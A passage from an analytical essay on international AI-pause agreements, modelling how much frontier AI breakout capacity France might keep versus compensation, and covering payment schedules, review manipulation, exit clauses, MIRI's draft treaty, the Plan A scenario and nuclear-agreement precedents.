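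## Trading tolerated capacity against benefits

France and the paying states have to agree on how much capacity France keeps and how much compensation it receives, and each depends on the other. A payment of 90 would be too much for a promise that left France six months from a frontier model, but too little to persuade it to give up all its capacity. The table lists the three prices from the main example and the price halfway between what France asks and what the paying states would give.

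| Breakout time | Asking price | Top price | Gap | Hold-back | Even-split price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 64.6 | 70 | 5.4 | 70.7 | 67.3 |
| 12 months | 75 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 87.5 |
| 15 months | 79 | 104.6 | 25.6 | 42 | 91.8 |
| 24 months | 87.5 | 110.9 | 23.4 | 25 | 99.2 |
| No latency | 100 | 120 | 20 | 0 | 110 |

With a breakout time of six months, the two sides could agree on a price of about 67, but France would then break out anyway. It needs 70.7 in unpaid benefits to prefer staying, and the paying states would give at most 70. If they foresee this, they won't sign. A breakout time of seven months removes the problem, because the paying states would then give up to 80 and France would need only 66.7 in unpaid benefits to stay. The problem also disappears if the paying states keep developing frontier AI, because France would then need only 35.4 at six months.

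A higher price isn't necessarily a better bargain for France. If France gave up all latency and split the gap evenly with the paying states, it would receive 110, which is 10 more than its asking price. If it kept a breakout time of 15 months, it would receive only 91.8, but this is 12.8 more than its asking price for that deal. The paying states would also gain 12.8 instead of 10. Both sides therefore benefit from making the gap as large as possible, though they may disagree over how to divide it.

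If the paying states' parliaments refused to spend more than 75, the states could buy a breakout time of at most 12 months, and France would receive only its asking price.

### When another month costs more than it is worth

Each month added to the breakout time raises both the minimum compensation the renouncing party will accept and the maximum the other side will pay. The gap between them widens as long as the maximum rises faster, so the best limit is the point where adding another month would raise both by the same amount.

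| Lengthening breakout time from | Raises the top price by | Raises the asking price by |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 to 7 months | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 to 13 months | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| 14 to 15 months | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 15 to 16 months | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 24 to 25 months | 0.40 | 0.70 |

In the main example, the two sides should stop at about 15 months, because going further would cost France more than it would be worth to the paying states.

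Negotiators don't need to hit this limit exactly. The gap is 25 at 12 months and 25.2 at 18, against a maximum of 25.6. Larger errors matter more if they make the breakout time too short. At nine months the gap is 4.5 below its maximum, but at 21 months it is only 1.3 below. If an estimate could be off by six months either way, negotiators should therefore aim for about 19 months. The gap would then average 24.3, compared with 22.7 if they aimed for 15. This gives some support to the target of two to three years in *AI Breakout Time*, although the gap falls to 20.4 at three years.

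The agreement should state the limit as a breakout time in months, even if inspectors count chips. If training methods kept improving, a fixed number of chips would allow a shorter breakout time every year, so the permitted number would have to fall.

### What moves the best limit

The 15 months depend on the inputs. The next table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the main example | Best breakout time | Gap at that point |
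|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15 months | 25.6 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 10 months | 35.6 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No latency | 20 |
| Paying states need four months to respond, not two | 18 months | 23.4 |
| France is more likely to want to restart (p = 0.7) | 12 months | 35 |
| Late arrival is nearly worthless (h = 3 months) | No latency | 20 |

Cheaper monitoring lets the paying states tolerate more capacity, so France can keep more of what it values. If monitoring costs twice as much, the best compromise is a breakout time of about 30 months, with a gap of 14.6. That compromise is worse than complete renunciation, which needs no monitoring. If monitoring is as expensive as in Gan's main example, no price suits both sides unless the breakout time is at least about 32 months.

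France might consider a restart more likely because it trusts the agreement less. Its capacity would then be worth more to it as insurance, and the best limit would shorten to 12 months. The gap would grow to 35, but that figure is misleading because a distrustful France would also doubt that it would be paid. If it expected to receive only 80% of any promised sum, while the paying states expected to pay in full, the best limit would be between 10 and 11 months and the gap would be about 19.

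If late arrival is nearly worthless, France should sell all its capacity, apart from any that earns money in permitted work.

### Trading latency in parts

France could reach a 15-month breakout time with many combinations of chips, staff, weights and research. It should keep the parts it values highly and rivals fear little, and sell the parts that rivals fear more than France values them.

| Part | What France would most want to keep | What rivals would most want removed |
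|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data centres that run existing models | Large, closely linked clusters and hidden sites |
| Staff | Engineers who adapt models for customers | The few people who can direct frontier training |
| Weights | Models in daily use | Extensive further training of those models |
| Research | Medical, scientific and industrial applications | More efficient ways to train general models |

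The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how negotiators could divide each part. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They propose moving the chips from small sites into larger, monitored ones, where their owners could still use them remotely. A French hospital, for example, would keep its computing power, and rivals would have fewer possible hidden sites to worry about.

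Restrictions on staff can also be partial. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Restricting a few hundred specialists could therefore provide most of the reassurance without closing down a country's AI industry. France could also ask for these specialists' salaries as part of its compensation. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, set a precedent by giving former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work so that they wouldn't help other countries build weapons.

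Deleting weights is a poor basis for compensation, because France can't prove that it has kept no copies. A limit on further training is easier to check, because training takes many chips. Under the draft, states could keep using old models but could retrain them only with a fixed amount of computing power.

The paying states should also find out which part would take longest to replace. Suppose France needed 12 months to rebuild its largest data centre and could reassemble its research team in that time. If it had already given up the data centre, dismissing the team would seriously harm its AI industry without lengthening the breakout time.

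Some of France's latency comes from what it can learn from the leader, so it isn't France's to sell. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its breakout time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9. The leader could therefore gain more time by guarding its own methods than by buying a substantial cut in French research, though Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

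To see how much a selective bargain can add, suppose France has one training cluster of 40,000 closely linked chips and ten regional centres with 2,000 chips each.

| | Value to France | Value of removal to the paying states |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training cluster | 9 | 20 |
| Regional centres | 16 | 6 |

If France closed everything, the paying states would gain 26 and France would lose 25, for a joint gain of only 1. If it closed half of everything, the joint gain would be half as much. If it gave up the cluster and kept the regional centres, the joint gain would be 11.

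Inspecting the regional centres could increase the joint gain. Suppose inspections cost the paying states 1 and exposed French secrets worth 1, but reduced the remaining danger from 6 to 2. The joint gain would rise to 13. France would have given up 10 in total and the paying states would be 23 better off before paying, so a payment of 16.5 would leave each side 6.5 better off.

The risk from the regional centres depends partly on whether France keeps the cluster. Without the cluster, a French government that wanted to break out might try to link the centres, which would make them more dangerous than the table suggests. France would lose little by agreeing to limit the speed of connections between them, because ordinary customers rarely need the centres to work as a single machine.

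### Letting France choose its contract

The paying states don't know why France values its capacity. They could learn something by offering several contracts and watching which one it picks, a method economists call screening.

Suppose the paying states offer France 80 if it keeps all its capacity, 86 if it keeps the capacity under limits that make training difficult, and 95 if it gives the capacity up. A France that trusted the agreement would value unrestricted capacity at 10 and limited capacity at 8. If it depended on the computing power for public services, those values would be 20 and 18. A France that planned to break out would value unrestricted capacity at 30, after allowing for the payments it would lose, and limited capacity at only 5. The table shows each payment plus the value of the capacity France would keep.

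| France's situation | Keep everything | Keep it under limits | Give it up | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Trusts the agreement | 90 | 94 | 95 | Give it up |
| Needs the computing power | 100 | 104 | 95 | Keep it under limits |
| Plans to break out | 110 | 91 | 95 | Keep everything |

Each version of France picks a different contract. Without the middle contract, a France that needed computing power for its hospitals would make the same choice as one that planned to cheat.

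A government that planned to cheat would soon realise that choosing to keep all its capacity revealed its plan. If that choice brought inspections close enough to make a breakout impossible, the government would do better to give up its capacity and take 95. Imitating a government with no plan to cheat in this way is harmless, because the capacity would really be gone.

Imitation becomes dangerous if France can hide part of what it claims to give up. If it could secretly keep capacity worth 20, the third contract would be worth 115 to it, and it would choose that contract even if nobody was suspicious. It would then receive the largest payment and still be able to break out. In this example, France gains by cheating this way whenever the hidden capacity is worth more than 15, the difference between the highest and lowest payments. The paying states should therefore offer a large premium only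 for things that inspectors can confirm are gone, such as a training cluster, and hardly any for deleted weights.

The paying states also can't always infer France's motive from the contract it chooses. If France feared that they would stop paying, it might value unrestricted capacity at 30 as insurance and choose the same contract it would choose if it planned to cheat.

A state that plans to cheat could behave like an honest one for years. Scher and colleagues are concerned that a country might join their agreement, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Under their draft, members could normally sell chips to one another, but both the United States and China would have to consent to any sale of chipmaking equipment. Chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. This suggests paying France in chips or services that need regular replacement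 instead of in factories.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Two published proposals differ widely on how much computing power a state may keep. MIRI's draft would almost completely stop the growth of AI capability. It defines its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Activity | Limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training without approval | Up to 10^22 FLOP |
| Training with approval and inspectors | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
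| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Any training run | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips outside inspected sites | At most 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster |

The ban starts slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the thresholds are meant to exclude most household and personal use. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. States would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared sites.

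These limits apply to how chips are used, so a state could still own many of them. By the same arithmetic, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in less than three hours. If it worked as efficiently as the small cluster, it could complete a training run a thousand times larger in about four months. If a French government expelled the inspectors from such a site, it might need to build little more before starting such a run.

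Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the breakout time may be too short. They estimate that if states decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to keep the chips, because they think inspectors can track them and check how they are used, and because shutting them all down would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI.

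The price formulas support this choice only if monitoring is cheap enough. At the main example's monitoring cost, a ten-year breakout time leaves a gap of 18.4, compared with 25.6 at 15 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the ten-year breakout time leaves the larger gap, 16.7 compared with 14.6 at 30 months. But a breakout time of four months is too short in either case, so the draft would also need to slow a restart.

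Several terms of an agreement could limit members' capacity for breakout. Inspectors could limit the chips' speed, the precision of their calculations, or the connections between them. Concentrating chips in fewer sites would make them easier for other states to disable. The United States and China could also cap annual chip production at a level that lets members replace old chips but not stockpile enough for a rapid breakout.

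The draft's research restrictions also protect the breakout time, because research can reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If that requirement fell by a factor of three each year, then after two years 16 H100s could do in 81 days what now takes them two years. A single discovery can also reduce it suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

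Under the draft, tolerated capacity is itself a form of compensation. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips or buy new ones, which Scher and colleagues describe as a positive incentive to join. France would give up frontier training but keep its income from running existing models and its access to new chips. This makes membership attractive to a state that needs computing power for ordinary services, but less so to one that mainly wants military advantage.

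Some people object that countries outside the agreement could keep developing frontier AI and overtake its members. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter such projects without including every country. That answer is stronger for France, which depends on foreign chips, than for a country with its own chip industry.

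Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They also expect the halt may need to last for decades, which would give a hidden project a long time to succeed. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thought extinction much less likely would probably want far more compensation.

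### Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, allows much more latency. It is meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios in *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare.

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor to the scenario, describes a shared ceiling on capability that rises until the mid-2030s. AI development would then pause at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on safety. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems produced.

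According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A, and another hundredfold by 2040. Countries other than the United States and China would hold 45% of it in 2040, compared with 12% before the deal. Plan A would therefore partly compensate countries like France with the computing power that a breakout requires.

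The AI Futures Project has several reasons for allowing this growth. A reply in *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion of the scenario's open problems, explains that new algorithms can spread to secret projects but chips can't, so the plan expands computing power and heavily restricts progress in algorithms. More computing power also lets developers use less efficient methods that are easier to supervise, such as models that reason in readable text. The economic growth would also give governments a reason to stay in the agreement.

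Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks by 2033 and less than a day by 2040. In the main example, monitoring a two-week breakout time would cost 400 even if the paying states could respond immediately, which is more than three times what a complete renunciation is worth to them.

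Plan A therefore relies on a threat to destroy the chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular electronic permission from the other country to keep running. If either country cheated, both would lose their data centres and fall back on smaller reserves in roughly the proportions they held before the deal.

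Davidson doubts that this threat would work. A country would have to detect cheating within days, perhaps while its rival was using millions of AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspections. It would then have to destroy the data centres before the rival could defend them or copy its improved models elsewhere. Above all, it would have to be willing to destroy both countries' data centres when it could instead join the race and keep its own. To prevent a quick recovery, it would also have to destroy chip factories and automated industry, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

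The data centres resemble a hold-back, because a country that cheats could lose them. But a paying state saves money by withholding it from France, while a country that punishes cheating under Plan A gives up much of its own economy. This makes Plan A's threat less credible, even though the penalty is far larger. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centres, without human approval. Governments would probably be even more reluctant to agree to that.

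France complicates the arrangement further. Davidson points out that if Europe reached the frontier and only China could reach some of its data centres, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's computing power by itself. It would have to trust China, its main rival, to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break the agreement together.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's scenario, raises the separate problem that the two governments have no agreed way to settle disputes before they escalate to destruction. When a Chinese company in the scenario develops a risky new technique, the American and Chinese presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. The essay also notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts may disagree about whether a training method is dangerous. A country that depended less on AI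 could trigger the destruction to weaken its rival.

In a reply published with the essay, one of the scenario's authors invites proposals for a better procedure and argues that even an unstructured agreement would improve on the present race. That may be true, but a government would take a serious risk by putting its economy within a rival's reach without knowing which actions would provoke an attack.

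Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Breakout would thus take many years with hidden chips, but could take only days with inspected ones. An agreement focused only on finding hidden chips would miss the larger source of breakout capacity.

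Under Gan's model, Plan A could outlast the 18.9-month limit in the main example or fall short of it. Davidson cites a projection in which computing power grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040, much slower than the fourfold growth in the model. A rough extrapolation suggests that the agreement could then last about three years if computing power doubles each year, and the full five if it grows by a factor of 1.3. This assumes that China remains a weak follower, but Plan A would make algorithms public and bring China closer to the United States in computing power, which could shorten the agreement again or rule it out.

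Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. This would keep latency lower, but better software could leak to secret projects and might produce systems whose reasoning people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer. He would start with software because governments could add chips later if that approach went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already built.

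The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* calls for a detailed scenario that limits computing power instead of algorithms, and notes that such limits might be easier to enforce. A participant in the debate on the project's announcement of the plan estimates that heavily restricting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving.

Nate Soares of MIRI would go further and stop development altogether. According to the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut development down. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but expects it to be unstable and hard to win support for. Astral Codex Ten cites the American-Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted for decades but expired in 2026,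 as a sign of how such agreements end. If an agreement is likely to collapse within 10 or 20 years, the capacity each side keeps will determine how dangerous the collapse is. The growing stock of chips is therefore a serious weakness of Plan A.

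## Spreading payment over time and pricing withdrawal

With a breakout time of 12 months, France and the paying states would split the gap evenly at a price of 87.5. If France received all of it at signature, it would have nothing left to lose by breaking out. The hold-back is 50, so the paying states can hand over at most 37.5 at signature.

The remaining 50 needs careful scheduling because the temptation to break out doesn't shrink as the payments arrive. Suppose the agreement lasts ten years and both sides discount the future at 5% a year. Ten equal annual payments together worth 87.5 at signature would be about 11.3 each. After the fifth, the remaining payments would be worth only 49.1, and France would do better to break out even if the paying states had never missed a payment.

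The paying states could instead give France 37.5 at signature, 2.5 at the end of each year and 50 when the limits expire. The annual 2.5 is interest on the 50, so this schedule is also worth 87.5 at signature.

| After the payment in year | Still unpaid: ten equal payments | Still unpaid: 50 held to the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signature | 87.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 80.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 50 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 50 |
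| 9 | 10.8 | 50 |

Finke recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension, but warns that AI developers who expect no renewal could use the last years to prepare for a restart. Payments that tapered off would add to this risk, because France would have the least to lose in those years. If the parties extended the agreement, the 50 would have to stay unpaid for two more years, with interest.

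### Which benefits France can lose

Annual payments are the simplest benefit to withhold, but the paying states' parliaments would have to approve them every year. With escrow, a neutral custodian holds the 50 from the start and pays France the interest. France doesn't have to rely on future budgets, but the paying states have to raise the money immediately. Both sides have to trust the custodian to decide whether France has broken the agreement.

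Although the paying states can switch off access to their AI models within minutes, this access is a weaker hold-back than its full value suggests. If access is worth 5 a year to France, permanent access is worth 100 at 5% interest. But France would have its own frontier model 12 months after breaking out. If that model could do the same work, France would lose only one year of access, worth about 5. Access to computing power or markets would be a better hold-back, because France would still need them after a successful breakout.

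The paying states can't take back training methods they have taught, and they would struggle to recover chips they have delivered. Both benefits must therefore count toward the 37.5 that France may receive at signature. Delivering chips could also shorten France's breakout time. If it fell from 12 months to ten, the hold-back would rise from 50 to 56.1 and the top price would fall from 100 to 95.

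### If the paying states stop paying

Deferred money deters a breakout only if France expects to receive it. If France thinks it has an 80% chance of being paid, the paying states have to promise 62.5 to provide a hold-back worth 50. France also needs 25 at signature to reach its asking price of 75, so the lowest acceptable price rises to 87.5. If France puts the chance below two-thirds, the lowest acceptable price exceeds 100, which is the most the paying states would give, so no agreement is possible.

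France's main security against default is its retained breakout capacity. Suppose the paying states owe France 50 and value its renunciation at 120. If France restarted, they would lose that 120, halved for every 12 months the restart took. With a breakout time of 12 months, defaulting would save them 50 but lose them 60 if France restarted, so they do better to pay. With a breakout time of 24 months, they would lose only 30, so they would gain by defaulting.

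For each breakout time, the unpaid amount must therefore be large enough that France isn't tempted to break out, but small enough that the paying states aren't tempted to default.

| Breakout time | Even-split price | Least to leave unpaid | Most that latency secures | Payment at signature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 months | 87.5 | 50 | 60 | 27.5 to 37.5 |
| 15 months | 91.8 | 42 | 50.5 | 41.3 to 49.8 |
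| 24 months | 99.2 | 25 | 30 | 69.2 to 74.2 |
| No latency | 110 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

The more capacity France gives up, the larger the share of its compensation it should receive at signature. A state that dismantled everything would need full payment in advance, because it could neither break out nor punish a default.

This security works only if the paying states believe France would restart. Its engineers might have left, or a new government might not want the expense. If the paying states saw only a 50% chance of a restart, a 12-month breakout time would secure a debt of 30, less than the 50 that must stay unpaid. No payment schedule would then protect both sides, and France would need some other security.

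The paying states could pay France in stages as it dismantles its capacity. Lengthening its breakout time from 12 to 24 months raises France's asking price by 12.5. France would risk that whole amount if it did all the work before being paid, but only 2.5 at a time if it worked in five steps of equal value and was paid after each. The last payment is the least secure, because the paying states would lose no later steps by refusing to make it. A custodian could hold the money for that step alone, which would cost much less than an escrow for the whole price. Some dismantling is hard to divide this way, though, because cutting the links in a single large cluster might account for most of the 12 added months.

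A third country could also hold the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest placing key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A similar arrangement could protect France. The host would hold France's chips as long as the other states kept paying and return them if the payments stopped, so France would have a short breakout time only when it needed one. But stored chips become outdated, and the paying states might pressure the host.

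Scher and colleagues also describe chips that need regular approval from several parties to keep running. If the paying states controlled those approvals, they could stop the payments and disable France's chips on the same day. At least one neutral party would need the power to keep the chips running.

### A price that goes out of date

Breakout time shrinks during a mutual pause, so a price set correctly at signature does not stay correct. After two years of compliance in Gan's main example, the hold-back has risen to 71.8 and the top price has fallen to about 67, so the two sides could not agree on a price if they had to sign again. If the paying states left only 50 unpaid, France would have a reason to break out almost as soon as the decline began. They could leave 71.8 unpaid from the start, but France could then receive only 15.7 at signature.

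Gan names three possible remedies: a response-time standard that changes with the date, an earlier scheduled restart, or additional safeguards. A review clause could provide the changing standard by requiring regular measurement of breakout time and matching adjustments to the agreement.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits need to change, and all members meet every three years to assess the agreement. In Gan's main example, the first of these meetings would take place about 17 months after the pause stopped being worth its monitoring costs. The technical body can change definitions and methods sooner, but the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can veto its changes, so either country might be able to block a tighter limit on itself.

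A review every six months would suit the main example better. Inspectors would count the chips, and a technical panel would estimate how long a restart using them would take. The result would trigger a response the parties had agreed in advance.

| Measured breakout time | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 7 months | France seals enough chips to restore 12 months before it receives any further payment |
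| 7 to 12 months | France removes or seals capacity within 60 days, and payments continue |
| 12 to 18 months | No change |
| Above 18 months | France may regain some capacity or receive part of the unpaid money early |

The lowest band begins where the hold-back becomes larger than the asking price. Between 12 and 18 months, the gap between the two prices hardly changes, so small adjustments wouldn't be worth a dispute. France would also need a margin because breakout time can change between reviews. In Gan's example, it falls by 1.75 months in the first half-year, so France should start at about 14 months to stay above 12.

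Restoring the breakout time is usually better than reducing the payment. If the breakout time has fallen to 8.61 months, as it does after one year in Gan's example, returning it to 12 months costs France 5.4 and is worth 10.3 to the paying states. France should bear that cost if the original price covered a 12-month breakout time throughout the agreement, but the paying states should bear it if the price covered only the breakout time at signing.

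The parties should settle the formula for reviews before they sign. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, distinguishes bargaining over new benefits from renegotiation, in which one side threatens to stop cooperating unless the terms improve. Twice-yearly reviews without a formula would invite such threats each time. Fearon also argues that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but gives states a reason to hold out for better terms, since the terms will bind them for longer. Regular reviews could make the first price less important, and so easier to agree on, if each review didn't reopen the whole bargain.

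### Manipulating a review

France would gain by overstating its breakout time. If it passed off 12 months as 24, the even-split price would rise by 11.7, and the paying states could release half of the 50 they were holding back. France might report working chips as broken or tell its engineers to perform badly in tests. It might also send chips abroad shortly before the count and bring them back afterwards. Inspectors could make this harder by counting at unannounced times and using the review date only to publish the result.

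The paying states would gain from the opposite error. If they convinced the panel that a 12-month breakout time was really 8.61 months, the even-split price would fall by 7.8. They could also use the estimate to demand cuts that mainly harmed French companies competing with their own.

Using the middle of three estimates, from France, the paying states and a neutral panel, would limit both tactics. If France reported 24 months, the paying states six and the panel 12, the result would be 12. Neither side could push the result past the panel's figure by exaggerating in its own favour. The panel would become the obvious target for pressure or bribery, so its members should serve fixed terms and publish their methods.

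Fines for false data would need to grow with the size of the error. Overstating breakout time by one month, from 12 to 13, raises the even-split price by 1.6. If inspectors had a one-in-three chance of catching the lie, a fine of 5 would be just enough to deter it. Deterring a claim of 24 months instead of 12 would require a fine of about 35, which the custodian could take from the 50 in escrow.

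The paying states can also change the true breakout time. If they continued frontier development and published a better training method, France could restart sooner without having done anything. A fair clause would make them pay for the resulting cuts, because otherwise they could weaken French industry by publishing their own research.

Either side might also refuse to accept a result. The paying states would have a reason to cause a deadlock if it suspended payments, and France would have a reason to cause one if it suspended the limits. The limits should therefore stay in force during a dispute, while the paying states send the money to the custodian. France would have to wait for its money, but the paying states would save nothing by delaying.

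### How much notice a departing state should give

Most treaties let members leave lawfully. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 treaties. Of these, 60% had an exit clause, although more than half of the security agreements did not, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. The most common notice periods were 12 months and six months. If a treaty has no exit clause but its nature implies a right to leave, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires 12 months' notice, according to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012).

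Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. The period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. Construction can take as little as four months, so members that gave notice when it began would be free to train when it ended.

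Finke's figure assumes that members can't prevent or predict the outsider's purchase of chips, and that construction doesn't get faster. If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would leave out the exit clause. The argument also depends on latency, because a member that had dismantled its data centres would still have to rebuild them after the four months, by which time the outsider could be training.

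Scher and colleagues want the notice period for withdrawal to protect the countries that stay. Under their draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. Before leaving, it must hand over or permanently disable every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and other critical assets, such as advanced chipmaking equipment. If it tries to develop superintelligence after leaving, it can still face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military action. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements to disarm before leaving go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

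The evidence gives some support to a longer notice period. Finke's four months is only at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) points out that notice in those 86 agreements tended to be longer where members had a stronger incentive to cheat. It also examines 619 environmental agreements and finds that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, although few agreements had them.

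These studies measure how governments write treaties and which ones they sign. They don't show that longer notice keeps a tempted state from cheating. A year also matters far more in AI than in most environmental policy. Notice periods in arms control treaties vary widely too. Finke lists three months for New START, the last American-Russian nuclear arms treaty, six months for its predecessor START, and two years for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

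Notice periods may also be unsuitable for some risks. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites a finding by Koremenos that treaties addressing commitment problems tend to have longer waiting periods, during which no member may leave. The Paris climate agreement set a three-year waiting period followed by a year's notice. A waiting period would suit paying states that trusted the present French government but worried about the next one.

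### What each exit rule does to the price

A notice requirement delays a lawful restart, so it affects France much as a longer breakout time would. If France needs 12 months of work to reach the frontier and must first give four months' notice, it gets there after 16 months. Its option to restart is then worth 19.8 instead of 25, and its asking price rises from 75 to 80.2.

Notice gives the paying states more time to respond to an open withdrawal, but it doesn't help against a secret breakout. The table therefore gives two top prices. The first assumes that France would always leave openly. The second assumes that half of the monitoring cost is for guarding against secret breakouts and stays the same under every rule.

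| Exit rule, with a 12-month breakout time | Asking price | Top price: exit always open | Top price: half the cost is for secrecy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No notice | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Four months' notice | 80.2 | 105.7 | 102.9 |
| 12 months' notice, chips kept | 87.5 | 110.9 | 105.5 |
| 12 months' notice, chips removed | 100 | 120 | 110 |

If France would always leave openly, four months' notice slightly widens the gap between the two prices, from 25 to 25.5, but longer notice narrows it. If half the cost is for secrecy, every notice period narrows the gap, and removing the chips cuts it to 10. France gives up a valuable option in that case, while the paying states still have to watch for cheating. These figures assume that France can't prepare during the notice period. If it could build data centres in those months, France would lose less by giving notice, but the paying states would also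 gain less extra time.

Exit terms also affect whether France would leave lawfully. With 50 unpaid, staying in the agreement and breaking out in secret are each worth 75 to France. After an open withdrawal, its rivals would resume development too, so a restart would be worth 39.7 with four months' notice, 25 with 12 months' notice and nothing if France had to surrender its chips. If a lawful exit also cost France the full 50, a government determined to restart would gain more by breaking out in secret.

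The agreement could correct this by letting a state that leaves lawfully still receive part of the unpaid money. France would need to receive 35.3 of the 50 under a four-month rule and all 50 under a 12-month rule. If it had to surrender its chips, even the full 50 would be too little. Helfer similarly warns that, in treaties generally, exit terms that are too harsh can prevent an agreement or lead to widespread violations. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on the threat of force to deter cheating, but that threat is hardly believable against France.

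Exit terms should bind the paying states too. If they could leave with four months' notice, France would go eight months without payments before it could reach the frontier. Their notice period should therefore be at least as long as France's breakout time, and France should receive the money in escrow if they leave. There is precedent for obligations that outlast a treaty. Helfer notes that some investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to 20 years after a party withdraws.

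A default by the paying states needs a separate rule. Under MIRI's withdrawal article, France would have to surrender its chips even if it left because its payments had stopped, and it would then lose its security against the default. *Terminating Treaties* distinguishes ordinary withdrawal from ending a treaty in response to another party's breach. An agreement could treat a missed payment as such a breach, which would free France from both the notice period and the duty to remove its chips. The custodian should first confirm the default, so that France couldn't use a banking delay as an excuse to restart.

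## What nuclear agreements paid for limits on latency

North Korea, Libya and Iran each accepted limits on a nuclear programme in return for benefits. Each agreement specified what the state would give up and receive, though none put a price on a month of breakout time. The agreements can therefore serve as a rough check on the reasoning about France.

### North Korea: oil for a freeze

By mid-1994, North Korea had unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five bombs, and a plant at the same site could extract it. Two larger reactors under construction would have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

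North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States that October. Under it, North Korea shut the small reactor and the extraction plant and stopped work on the larger reactors, while inspectors watched the site. The rods went into sealed canisters but stayed in the country, and North Korea didn't have to dismantle anything for years. Its breakout time was probably about six months, since that is how long it said the extraction took when it later broke the seals.

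In return, the United States arranged deliveries of heavy fuel oil that rose to 500,000 tons a year. The agreement describes the oil as an offset for the energy lost through the freeze, and the quantity is consistent with that. An ordinary power station could generate about 1.9 terawatt-hours of electricity from that much oil, roughly what the three reactors (255 megawatts in total) would have supplied running 85% of the time. The oil therefore replaced the civilian part of V, the value of what the state gave up.

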